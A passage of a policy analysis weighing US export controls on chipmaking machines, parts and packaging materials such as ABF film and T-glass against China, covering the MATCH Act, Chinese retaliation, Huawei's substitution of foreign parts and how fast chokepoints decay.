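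| Machines | Slow, because existing machines run for years | Easy before the rule starts | Easier at export, hard inside China | High if the rule covers machines for ordinary chips |
| Machine parts and servicing | Medium, as parts wear out | Easy for many parts, impossible for an engineer's visit | Hard for small parts | Similar to machines, but also affects factories already running |
| Materials | Fast once stocks run out | Cheap, though some materials spoil | Very hard for small quantities | High where ordinary electronics use the same material |

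Chinese companies have already stockpiled lithography machines. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) reported that they bought 90 immersion DUV machines from ASML in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. A later export ban can't stop those machines from printing chips.

Materials vary more in how easily they can be stockpiled. ABF and prepreg contain partly cured resin that slowly hardens, so factories usually keep them cold and use them within months. Glass cloth lasts longer. A substrate maker that already knew which chips it was supplying could also turn its ABF into finished substrates before a control began. Helium, which chip factories use for cooling, is much harder to store. Trivium China's *Beyond export controls* puts imports at well over 85 percent of China's helium supply and reports that the state keeps no reserve. But most of the imports come from Qatar and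 Russia, so the United States couldn't cut them off by itself.

Diversion is easiest to notice when goods are large and few, like EUV machines, each of which fills three Boeing 747s. But once a machine is in China, American inspectors need permission from the Chinese authorities to see it, which can take weeks or months, and security staff escort them. Chips are easier to hide. TSMC made nearly three million chiplets (parts of a processor) for the Chinese design firm Sophgo, and the House Select Committee on the CCP reports that Sophgo diverted them to Huawei.

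Film would be even harder to police, because even a large substrate, 10 centimetres square with 18 layers of film, uses only 0.18 square metres. At that rate, 200,000 chips would need 36,000 square metres before waste, which is about 0.25 percent of world demand in 2024 and would cost about $1.4 million. Six million chips would need about 8 percent of that year's demand, which would be more noticeable but would still cost only about $43 million. Ajinomoto's dominance makes policing easier because it knows nearly all the first buyers, but it may not know if a buyer in a third country resells a few rolls.

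The same film goes into substrates for PCs and ordinary servers. A rule that exempted civilian buyers would leave a large legal supply within reach of Chinese AI chipmakers, while a rule without an exemption would hit China's whole ABF substrate industry. A control on copper foil or laminate could hurt American buyers directly, because factories in China, some of them foreign-owned, use these materials to make boards for export.

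### Whether it helps that materials run out

CSET's 2021 brief predicted that controls on materials would work faster than controls on machines, because a factory has to keep buying materials. The effect may still be small.

Suppose China can make 1 million AI chips this year and plans to buy enough foreign machines to raise that number by 500,000 each year. The table compares a ban on new machines with a ban on a packaging material. Suppose also that China can't replace the foreign machines within five years, but it has six months' stock of the material and will have a domestic replacement after three years.

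| Year | No control | Machine ban | Material ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 0.5 million |
| 2 | 1.5 million | 1.0 million | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 million | 1.0 million | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 million | 1.0 million | 2.5 million |
| 5 | 3.0 million | 1.0 million | 3.0 million |
| Total | 10 million | 5 million | 6 million |

The material ban works almost at once, but the machine ban denies China more chips over five years. This result depends heavily on how long replacement takes. If the new material took four years instead of three, the material ban would deny 6.5 million chips and overtake the machine ban. If China had instead stored two years' supply, the material ban would deny only 2 million.

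A material ban might also only delay some of the chips. Chip factories could keep making processor dies during the shortage and store them until a Chinese film was ready. With enough packaging capacity and memory, China would eventually get most of the 4 million missing chips, though some would be more than two years late and less competitive by then. A machine ban would prevent the dies from being made.

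Withdrawing parts and servicing could make a machine ban work faster. If this disabled a fifth of the remaining machines each year from the second year on, five-year output in the example would fall from 5 million to about 3.4 million. Machines need a steady supply of parts, just as substrate factories need film, but the parts are often harder to copy.

The choice therefore depends partly on when a loss of computing power would matter most. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a dispute about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls think the United States has a limited time, perhaps only months, in which its lead in computing power could be decisive. If they are right, a short delay now could be worth more than a bigger loss in five years, which strengthens the case for controlling materials. Critics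 of tighter controls, such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, expect more gradual progress. On that view, a control has to last, which favours controlling machines.

### The case for machines and their parts

McGuire, who previously worked on export controls at the White House and State Department, calls chipmaking equipment the most decisive point of American leverage. This equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory. Five companies from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for it, and the most advanced Dutch and Japanese machines contain parts that only American companies make. McGuire estimates that a factory using only Chinese machines could probably make chips no more advanced than the 90 nm process, which came to market in 2004. ASML's chief executive expected China to need 10 to 15 years to match the company's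 most advanced machines.

Nobody has made a comparable estimate for ABF, but Chinese companies already sell competing films in small batches. The evidence that controls would have a lasting effect is much stronger for machines than for ABF.

Parts matter because Chinese toolmakers need them to build their own machines. BIS has put most of these toolmakers on the Entity List, but Japan and the Netherlands hadn't restricted sales to them when McGuire testified. Toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from several vendors, so a Chinese company that loses an American supplier can buy from a Japanese one.

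Allied companies also gained from the differences in machine controls. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American companies could not supply, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50 percent. McGuire therefore proposes a much wider set of controls:

- Restrict all machines that process 300 mm wafers, the size that every advanced chip factory uses, throughout China.
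- Restrict all DUV lithography machines throughout China, instead of only at certain factories.
- Suspend the exemption from the foreign direct product rule for 33 countries, and restore it for each one that matches US controls.
- Restrict foreign companies' servicing of machines at advanced Chinese factories.

The 300 mm rule would reach well beyond AI, since many factories that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances use the machines it covers. McGuire sees this as an advantage, because China's share of world production of these mature chips could rise from 34 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2027. Buyers of cheap chips would probably see it as a drawback.

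The House Select Committee on the CCP argues for country-wide controls by comparing two kinds of lithography machine. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of all of China, which still can't make "5 nm" chips at scale. DUV rules covered only some factories, and China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. Lists of factories also go out of date. The committee cites a Reuters report that the chipmaker Huali was preparing a "7 nm" production line in Shanghai at a plant not on the Entity List. By the time allied governments agree to restrict such a plant, it may already have all the machines it needs.

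The comparison is persuasive evidence that a rule's scope matters, but the rules explain only part of the difference in results, because EUV machines are also harder to copy than DUV machines and only one company makes them.

The evidence on servicing is also mixed. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help. But the committee cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese factories had upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers. A servicing ban might therefore reduce output more slowly than McGuire expects.

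China's own toolmakers are advancing too. McGuire puts their share of their home market at 14 percent in 2023. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) reports that they made about 35 percent of the tools installed in Chinese chip factories in 2025, up from about 25 percent a year earlier. The two measures may not be strictly comparable, but the share is clearly rising. China can replace many of the easier-to-make machines with its own while still lagging badly in the hardest ones.

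### Objections to wider controls

ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), from a Washington technology think tank, argues that American companies need foreign sales to pay for research. It cites Nvidia's $5.5 billion loss when the US government stopped sales of the H20. This objection to export controls is also serious for chipmaking machines, because the three leading American toolmakers sold China more than $20 billion of equipment in 2024, and every major equipment maker gets about 40 percent of its revenue there. It is weak for ABF, because the market is small and a Japanese company has nearly all of it.

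American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* warns that when American controls are stricter than those of Europe and Asia, foreign companies can make the sales that American companies lose. The gains of ASML and Tokyo Electron support this. McGuire uses the same evidence to argue for bringing allies' controls up to the American level, so the disagreement is partly about whether the allies would accept stricter controls.

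Controls could also speed up China's search for substitutes. Beijing wanted self-sufficiency before the chip controls (its "Made in China 2025" plan dates from 2015), but controls change what individual companies buy. A ban on ABF would give Chinese film producers the customers and test results they lack. This concern is stronger for film than for EUV machines, because a newcomer to EUV needs much more than a willing customer.

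The Biden administration promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, from Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, argues that the controls have since expanded to cover whole supply chains. Adding film and glass cloth would expand them further. Chokepoint analysis can supply a plausible case for controlling each new item without assessing whether the total is too large.

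Early judgments about controls also deserve caution. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) notes that commentators once called American sanctions on Huawei a "lethal blow". Huawei is now China's leading maker of AI chips.

### The MATCH Act

Much of the argument for machine controls is now in a bill before Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would replace controls on named Chinese factories with country-wide controls on chokepoint machines. According to Tech Policy Press, the bill's immediate targets are ASML's DUV machines and Tokyo Electron's etching and deposition tools.

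The bill, as the House Select Committee on the CCP described it in April, would require the State and Commerce departments to first ask allies to adopt matching restrictions. If gaps remained, the US government would have to close them itself, and could use foreign direct product rules, thresholds for American content, or restrictions on how buyers use the machines. The bill would also direct BIS to state that servicing machines under US jurisdiction at advanced Chinese factories is a violation, even if the original sale was legal.

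The bill would give allies a chance to negotiate before American rules applied to their companies, whereas McGuire's plan would suspend their exemptions first and restore them afterwards. Negotiating first is less likely to offend allied governments, but it gives Chinese factories more time to buy machines.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the bill and two others on AI chips to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

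The House published the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) five days later. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on the bill that week. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, lists the MATCH Act among the three measures in the text. As of 8 December, the MATCH Act was not law, but it was part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The act's wording may have changed since April.

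The bill is about machines, but a controversy about chips, which no ranking would capture, helped it advance. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties backed the package after criticism of Nvidia's leadership over its compliance with export controls. The descriptions of the MATCH Act don't mention package substrates, insulating film or glass cloth.

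### What China could withhold in return

China has often answered American controls with its own. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission matches its measures with the American actions that probably prompted them:

| Chinese measure | Announced | American action |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | July 2023 | Chip controls of October 2022 |
| Licences for graphite | October 2023 | Chip controls of October 2023 |
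| Licences for antimony | August 2024 | Talks in May and June 2024 on wider equipment controls |
| Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | Chip controls of December 2024 |
| Licences for certain tungsten, indium and other products | February 2025 | Tariffs |
| Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | April 2025 | Tariffs |

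China's first response took nine months, but its responses in October 2023 and December 2024 came in the same month as the American controls. China may have responded to the diplomatic talks in the antimony row before they had produced a rule, so asking allies to restrict a material could be enough to provoke retaliation. But not every Chinese measure is retaliation. The commission found no clear American trigger for China's 2025 controls on battery technology.

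*Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon* (Teer, 2026) reports that China introduced export controls on gallium, rare earths and at least seven other materials between 2023 and 2026. An official planning a control on ABF should therefore treat retaliation as likely and consider which goods China would restrict.

The commission concludes that losing Chinese printed circuit boards would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors, including defence and aviation. But it sees practical barriers to China cutting off the supply. Much of China's leverage comes from boards inside products that other countries assemble, and Chinese officials would find it hard to keep those products from American users without hurting the assemblers and China's own exporters. Raw materials are easier to target, because a few state-controlled companies sell them and customs officers can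 require the name of the final user.

Chip factories also depend on gases and chemicals that cost little compared with the chips. AEI estimates that an industry worth about $5 billion supports chip sales of about $1 trillion. In ChinaTalk's *The Chemistry of Chips*, an interview with the AEI study's authors, the host says China took 15 years to build a world-class industry in these gases. That pace suggests that a government could not develop a substitute quickly, but also that a lead in specialised materials may not last.

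Tungsten hexafluoride, a gas that chipmakers use to deposit tungsten metal, shows how a control on a raw material can reach a chip factory. *China’s Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint* (Bazilian, Matisek and Owens, 2026) found that the gas was still available in July despite reports that Japanese producers were leaving the business. But tungsten prices had jumped, and a chipmaker needs 18 to 24 months to qualify a new source. The need to qualify new sources protects China's position in tungsten, just as it protects Ajinomoto's in film.

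American chipmakers' direct purchases from China look small. Ruberry puts the share at a little over 5 percent, a figure that probably comes from a report published on 9 October by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body. *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026) gives the report's main findings. The industry spends roughly $27 billion a year on these inputs, so China's share is about $1.4 billion.

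Companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan supply 95 percent of the total, but only 68 percent of it comes from factories in those regions. At least 27 percent, or $7.3 billion, must come from their factories elsewhere. The trade association has an interest in showing that its members need government support, but its result agrees with the evidence from circuit boards that counting suppliers by headquarters can hide exposure.

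Neither share measures how much a cut-off would hurt, because a single missing gas can stop a factory. The Rhodium Group rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors, so each side can threaten to cut off something the other needs. The outcome of a dispute would depend on which side had larger stocks and could find substitutes sooner.

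### Japan's and Taiwan's consent

The foreign direct product rule can cover foreign machines because of the chips inside them. A roll of cloth contains no chips, so the fallback in the MATCH Act offers no obvious way to control it. The US government could threaten Nittobo or Ajinomoto with other penalties, but threats would be a hard way to secure their help, and American chip companies need both as suppliers. In practice, Japan would have to list the goods under its own export controls.

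A Japanese rule on film and cloth wouldn't be enough to deny China substrates. Taiwanese companies turn both materials into substrates, and South Korea and Japan make substrates too, so a Chinese chip designer that lost its local supplier could order from any of the three. A Japanese control limited to film might therefore mainly shift business from Chinese substrate makers to their foreign competitors. To cut off the supply, all three governments would need to control finished substrates, and Taiwan would also need to control laminate cores made with Japanese cloth.

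Such a control would cost Japanese exporters unusually little in 2026. Other customers are waiting for supplies, so Ajinomoto and Nittobo could sell them whatever they withheld from China. Once their new capacity opens, the companies will find lost Chinese orders harder to replace and will have more reason to oppose a control.

The shortage also reduces what a control would add. If China used to receive 100 units of film and gets 70 after Ajinomoto's reported cut, a complete ban would deny it only the remaining 70. The regulatory gap would still be close to 1, because no rule caused the cut. Multiplying that gap by past imports would therefore overstate the effect of a new rule.

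Chinese retaliation is probably the larger risk for Japan. China cut off Japan's supply of rare earths in 2010 during a territorial dispute, and Japan still gets about 60 percent of its rare earths from China. *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026) describes a growing vulnerability in tungsten-based chip materials as well. Japan would have to accept these risks for a policy meant mainly to preserve an American lead in AI, so it might ask for something in return, such as a share of emergency mineral stocks or a promise that American companies would give up comparable sales.

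Chinese export controls threaten TSMC's factories, so the company has asked suppliers for machines with alternative motors, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is seeking chipmaking equipment that doesn't contain Chinese rare-earth magnets*. Until TSMC gets them, the Taiwanese government has a reason to be cautious about a new dispute over laminate or substrates.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

All these choices depend on the overall direction of US policy. On 2 December 2026 the Rhodium Group published estimates for two possible paths. It measures the result by dividing the computing power installed in the United States by the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

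| Scenario | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional: China can rent American computing power through large US cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict: the US enforces rules on remote access and smuggling, and withdraws H200 licences | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In the strict scenario, the controls double the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. But by 2030, China's own chip production matters more than any other variable. If the American total is the same in both cases, fast growth gives China 3.4 times as much computing power as slow growth. A strict policy with fast Chinese growth ends at a ratio of 5, the same as a transactional policy with slow growth.

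This gives controls on machines, parts and perhaps materials a clear purpose. The strict scenario's measures mostly stop China from buying, smuggling or renting chips. Controls on inputs would influence whether China can make them, and so whether the 2030 ratio is closer to 17 or to 5. They would matter less in the transactional scenario, where China has another source of computing power and the ratio varies only between 5 and 3.

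Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled path between the two. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House to keep the US government from committing fully to either, while Beijing continues its drive for self-sufficiency. Indecision would especially weaken a control on ABF, because a long public debate would give Chinese companies time to stockpile finished substrates and test local films while Ajinomoto was still selling to them.

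## What happened when supplies were restricted

A chokepoint score describes the supply chain before anyone has used the chokepoint. Once a supplier stops selling, its customers have a reason to stockpile, redesign their products or help a local producer improve. The method assumes that, despite these responses, the chokepoint will last long enough to be worth using. A few real cases provide some evidence about that assumption, though none is a clear test of it.

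### Ajinomoto's cut in August 2026

ABF is the closest case. On 19 August 2026, James reported that Ajinomoto had told customers in mainland China it would cut their ABF film supply by 30 percent. A day earlier, *China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film* (Li, 2026) had described ABF as the latest pressure point in China's campaign for self-reliance in chips. In November, *AI封装升级驱动 供给刚性缺口下国产替代窗口已至*, by the Chinese broker Zhongtai Securities (2026), repeated the figure and added that Ajinomoto had attributed the cut to an "expected capacity shortfall" when it told customers.

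Ajinomoto is not known to have publicly confirmed the supply cut. The accounts by James and Zhongtai also share two other figures (a market share above 95 percent for Ajinomoto and Chinese self-sufficiency below 5 percent), so they may come from a single source. The cut could also be confused with a 30 percent price increase for the third quarter of 2026, which DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%* covers. The evidence for the supply cut is weaker than for the price increase, which Taiwanese substrate makers confirmed.

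If the report is right, the cut looks like a commercial decision. No known Japanese rule required it, and Ajinomoto was short of film for everyone. Large AI chips use a lot of film. Song cites a broker's estimate that a panel large enough for 270 small substrates yields only 20 of the size these chips need. Ajinomoto decided that month to put AI and other high-specification products first, and American chip companies had already reserved substrate capacity for years ahead. Chinese substrate makers are only starting to supply large packages, so they probably buy more of the film that Ajinomoto now treats as less urgent. Prioritizing by product could therefore have reduced supply to China even if Ajinomoto was not targeting Chinese buyers.

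Some evidence points the other way. In June, Ajinomoto's chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, said that existing capacity would meet demand until 2030, according to DIGITIMES's *味之素看好ABF需求至2030年 AI需求引爆擴產不輕言漲價* (2026). Two months later, the company was reportedly warning of a shortfall. Nakamura had qualified his forecast by pointing to faster growth in AI demand, so Ajinomoto may simply have revised it. According to James's headline, the cut followed Chinese curbs on rare earth exports, but that sequence doesn't establish a motive.

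Knowing which buyers lost supply and how long the cut lasts would help show whether the reason was commercial or political. If it was commercial, buyers of similar film in Taiwan and South Korea should also have lost supply, and Chinese customers should be supplied again when capacity grows. If it was political, the cut should have affected Chinese buyers regardless of what they made, and it should last.

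A commercial cut is much weaker than an export control. It doesn't make resale illegal, so a distributor in a third country can still ship film to Shenzhen, and Ajinomoto can resume sales at any time. The case is therefore better evidence of how Chinese buyers respond to scarcity than of what a Japanese licence requirement would achieve.

### Chinese films since August

A 30 percent cut is large compared with what Chinese producers can make. Suppose China needs 100 units of film, makes 5 and imports the other 95, all from Ajinomoto. The cut would reduce imports to 66.5 units, so Chinese producers would have to raise output from 5 units to 33.5, almost seven times as much, to meet the same need. If China's need also grew by 31 percent over the following year, which is Zhongtai's forecast for annual growth in world demand, they would have to make about 13 times their original output.

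On 15 August, just before the supply cut became public, CFi.CN listed film projects at four Chinese companies and described their progress as steady. By late November, two of the films had reached small-batch supply, according to Zhongtai, but two unlisted companies in Guangdong were still sending out samples. No Chinese film is known to have qualified for use in a large AI package.

Three months is too short to expect much more progress, since qualification commonly takes years. It is also too short to credit the cut with the progress so far, because the companies developed the films before August and might have reached small batches anyway. CFi.CN's November summary says that substitution has moved from expectation to real volume growth, but that is hard to reconcile with the small batches it also reports.

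Zhongtai describes technical barriers that help explain why progress is slow. The filler particles in the resin have to be sorted to within half a micrometre, and a 10 percent error in the amount of filler upsets the film's electrical properties. Zhongtai judges that only Ajinomoto and Sekisui have managed the balance so far. The machine that coats the film needs an extremely smooth die, and Chinese coating equipment does not yet meet the standard. A Chinese company could therefore get the recipe right and still depend on a foreign machine. It would also have to avoid infringing more than a hundred core patents, which cover everything from the resin to the patterning of the finished film.

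The product that these companies are trying to match is changing as well. Zhongtai cites forecasts by Ibiden, the Japanese substrate maker, that a high-end substrate will grow from 80 millimetres square in 2025 to 110 in 2028, and from 9 film layers on each side to 12. The amount of film per substrate rises to

(110 / 80)² × (12 / 9) = 1.89 × 1.33 = 2.52 times the 2025 level

A substrate that uses more film is more likely to contain a flaw. If flaws occur independently and at a constant rate per unit of film, a film that gives 90 percent good substrates at the 2025 size would give 77 percent at the 2028 size (0.90 to the power of 2.52). A worse film that gives 60 percent at the 2025 size would give 28 percent. The Chinese producer could therefore fall further behind even if the quality of its film stayed the same.

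TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026) reports that construction will start in 2028. Until the plant opens in 2032, Ajinomoto can add capacity only at its existing sites, which leaves competitors some time. Chinese substrate makers that can't get enough ABF will have a reason to keep testing local film.

### Huawei's replacements and stockpiles

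The restrictions on Huawei are less like a control on film, but they have lasted much longer. The United States put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, and a 2020 US rule on foreign-made chips led TSMC to stop supplying Huawei that September.

Huawei began by stockpiling. Its inventories rose 73 percent in a year, from 96.5 billion yuan at the end of 2018 to 167.4 billion at the end of 2019, according to its annual reports. It then redesigned its products. In early 2023 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said the company had replaced more than 13,000 parts with Chinese ones and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards in three years.

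These figures count parts, so a resistor has the same weight as a processor. Revenue is not a much better guide, because a company can recover its sales by moving into cars and cloud services without replacing the chips it lost. Huawei's sales fell by 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business, and by 2024 they were within 4 percent of the 2020 level.

Huawei's AI chips show more clearly which parts were hardest to replace. In 2025 TechInsights took apart several samples of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip at the time. It found processor dies made by TSMC and an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, HBM2E, made by the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. More than four years after the cut-off, Huawei was still using foreign parts in its leading AI chip.

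The dies probably came from the nearly three million that the design firm Sophgo diverted to Huawei. Each 910C uses two dies, so these would be enough for about 1.5 million chips, minus any ruined during packaging. Huawei had also bought memory before the rules took effect. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory because they expected an American restriction, which came that December. SemiAnalysis later estimated the stock at about 13 million stacks, or enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

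How long such a stock lasts depends on the other limits on chip production. Thirteen million stacks would last eight years at 200,000 chips a year, the official US estimate for 2025, but only 16 months at 1.2 million a year, the low end of Rhodium's range for 2027. An export control on memory could therefore appear to fail for several years, then start to limit output just as Chinese die production improved.

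Some 910Cs contain Chinese dies, which SMIC was making in 2025, according to Reuters. But counting finished Ascend chips overstates Chinese capability, because an unknown share of them contain foreign-made dies that Huawei obtained before the rules prevented it.

Memory may be the next import that China replaces. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its 2026 chips would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design. But a design doesn't establish who can manufacture the memory in volume, and in April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP still found virtually no Chinese supply.

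### Faster or slower than what?

Analysts disagree about whether American controls have sped up China's chip industry or held it back. ITIF's 2025 paper *Backfire* argued that controls had helped Huawei and hurt American companies, because Huawei developed its own technology while its former suppliers lost sales. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covered a September report with a similar finding.

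McGuire reached the opposite conclusion in late 2025 by comparing Huawei's published plans with Nvidia's. Nvidia's best chip was then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and McGuire expected the gap to grow to 17 times by the second half of 2027. The chip that Huawei planned for early 2026 was less powerful than the 910C, which would make sense if the 910C owed some of its performance to TSMC's dies. McGuire also estimated that Huawei would produce 5 percent as much total AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

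In the CSIS report *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) takes a position between the two, accepting that controls can delay China's progress but doubting that they can secure lasting American leadership. Wessner recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. ITIF compares Huawei with its earlier self. McGuire compares it with Nvidia. The effect of a control is a different quantity:

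effect = Chinese output with the control − Chinese output without it

Nobody can observe how many chips a company would have made without a control. Suppose a Chinese company made 50,000 AI chips a year before a control and makes 200,000 now, while the world leader makes 4 million. The control could look like a failure because the company's output has quadrupled, or like a success because that output is only 5 percent of the leader's. The same figures would be observed whether the company would otherwise have made 100,000 chips, in which case the control sped it up, or a million, in which case the control held it back.

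Each comparison is biased because it includes effects that the control didn't cause. Changes over time also reflect other events, including the AI boom and Chinese subsidies that began years earlier, and the gap with Nvidia partly reflects other differences between the companies, such as Nvidia's software and long head start. Huawei's output can also grow while falling as a percentage of Nvidia's. If Nvidia's output quadrupled and Huawei's went from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, Huawei's output would still have risen by 60 percent.

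Chinese producers have also advanced in goods that no foreign government restricted. Victory Giant mass-produces 70-layer circuit boards, Shengyi sells high-speed laminate, and Defu may supply copper foil for Nvidia's servers. At least some of the substitution in restricted goods would therefore probably have happened without the restrictions, which weakens ITIF's argument.

Huawei's phones are evidence for McGuire's side. Its 2020 flagship had a "5 nm" processor made by TSMC, while its 2023 flagship had a "7 nm" processor made by SMIC. If TSMC had been free to keep selling to Huawei, it is very unlikely that Huawei would have chosen an older process three years later. This comparison needs less guesswork than the others because Huawei already had the better processor and then lost access to it.

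The two readings also concern different outcomes. A control can raise the sales of Chinese toolmakers, who no longer have to compete with the best foreign machines, while lowering the number of good chips that China makes with their tools. The evidence favours ITIF on sales and effort, but at least through 2025 it favours McGuire on the quality and quantity of advanced chips. It is still unclear whether the extra effort will eventually make up for the lost chips, and the answer may well differ between products.

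### How quickly chokepoints decay

An analyst can express the loss of a chokepoint as an average annual rate. Three cases give very different results:

| Dependence | Earlier | Later | Average annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan on Chinese rare earths | About 90% in 2010 | About 60%, some 15 years later | 2.7% |
| Chinese chip factories on foreign tools | About 75% of tools installed in 2024 | About 65% in 2025 | 13% |
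| China on foreign EUV machines | 100% in 2019 | 100% in 2026 | 0% |

The definitions differ and the tool figure covers a single year, so these figures are rough guides to the possible range. Progress can also occur while the rate is still zero. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced the right kind of light but had not yet made working chips. Dependence on EUV machines could therefore stay at 100 percent for years and then fall quickly.

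A ranking that ignores these rates will favour whatever is scarce today. The product of the two gaps estimates what a new control would deny at the start. After that, the amount depends on how fast the technology gap closes:

denial after t years = regulatory gap before the control × technology gap at the start × (1 − d)ᵗ

Here d is the share of the technology gap that closes each year. In the illustrative ranking, ABF started at 0.86 and immersion DUV machines at 0.54. Suppose the gap for ABF closes by 30 percent a year, because a ban gives Chinese producers willing customers, and the gap for immersion DUV machines closes by 5 percent a year.

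| | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Sum of five annual values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABF | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 2.38 |
| Immersion DUV machines | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 2.44 |

The machines overtake the film in the second year and end slightly ahead over the whole period. Both rates are guesses, and the film would rank well ahead if it stayed unobtainable for five years. Nobody has enough data to estimate d for ABF yet. But the order at the top of the ranking depends on it, so an analyst should state a rate for each input, with a range, instead of implicitly assuming zero.

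The rate also depends on how the supplier behaves. In June 2026 Nakamura told the *Wall Street Journal* that Ajinomoto had not raised the price of ABF and would not do so just because it could, according to the Korean outlet Newspim's *아지노모토 ②버릴 뻔한 조미료 부산물, AI 칩 떠받치다* (2026). He reasoned that when something becomes too expensive, people develop ways to avoid using it. The price increase that DIGITIMES reported for the following quarter seems to conflict with his statement, although it had not yet taken effect. A supply cut gives customers an even stronger reason to look for alternatives than a high price does, because they can't get the material by paying more.

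Ajinomoto seems to be aware of the danger. Envalith's summary of its risk disclosures includes the possibility that substitutes for ABF will spread because governments require domestic production and customers want more than one source. If a Japanese official asked the company to stop selling to China, complying would increase that risk.

Stockpiling reduces the value of a control before it starts. The memory stockpile shows how much warning is enough, since Chinese companies were buying at least four months before the rule appeared. A ranking can allow for this by treating the control as having no effect until the stock runs out:

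delay = stock at the start / monthly use

Buyers may be unable to stockpile during a shortage. Zhongtai reports that customers wait more than six months for ABF and that Ajinomoto has committed some of its output until 2027. A Chinese substrate maker that heard rumours of a ban in December 2026 would struggle to order extra ABF. The same rumour could set off a rush of orders once supply is plentiful, so a shortage may be the best time to announce a control on a material.

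### A Chinese glass maker with Japanese customers

T-glass may already have weakened as a chokepoint, although no government has restricted it. The Japanese weavers' practice of selling only to companies that didn't deal with Huawei and its peers affected Chinese buyers much as an export control would.

Chinese companies responded by investing. The glass maker Guangyuan New Material is investing $1 billion in T-glass for AI chip packages. It has begun shipping the glass, and its customers include Panasonic and Resonac of Japan, according to a Nikkei report summarised in TrendForce's *China's Chip Material Suppliers Challenge Japanese Dominance* (2026). Other reports have described Chinese yields as too low for serious competition, but that now looks out of date, at least for this company.

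Panasonic and Resonac might be buying only small amounts to test, or using the cloth only in smaller packages, and Guangyuan's yield is unknown. The Japanese sales habit can't fully explain Guangyuan's entry, because the worldwide shortage would have made T-glass attractive to any company that could weave it. Panasonic probably cares more about getting cloth than about where it comes from.

Even so, the illustrative score for T-glass has to change. It was based on a technology gap of 0.80 and a regulatory gap of 0.85, which multiply to 0.68. If Guangyuan's shipments reduce the technology gap to 0.60, the score falls to 0.51 and T-glass drops below immersion DUV machines. A ranking based on reports from the start of 2026 would then have the two in the wrong order, because the shipments date from the middle of that year.

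Guangyuan's sales abroad also affect the other half of the analysis. A Japanese ban on T-glass exports would push more Chinese substrate makers towards Guangyuan, and the extra orders would help it raise its yield and lower its costs. It could then offer cheaper cloth to laminate makers in Japan and Taiwan, who are short of supply and would have good reason to accept. If enough of them came to rely on it, Beijing could restrict the cloth in turn. Japan's leverage over China would then have become a vulnerability for Japan and, through the laminates, for the United States.
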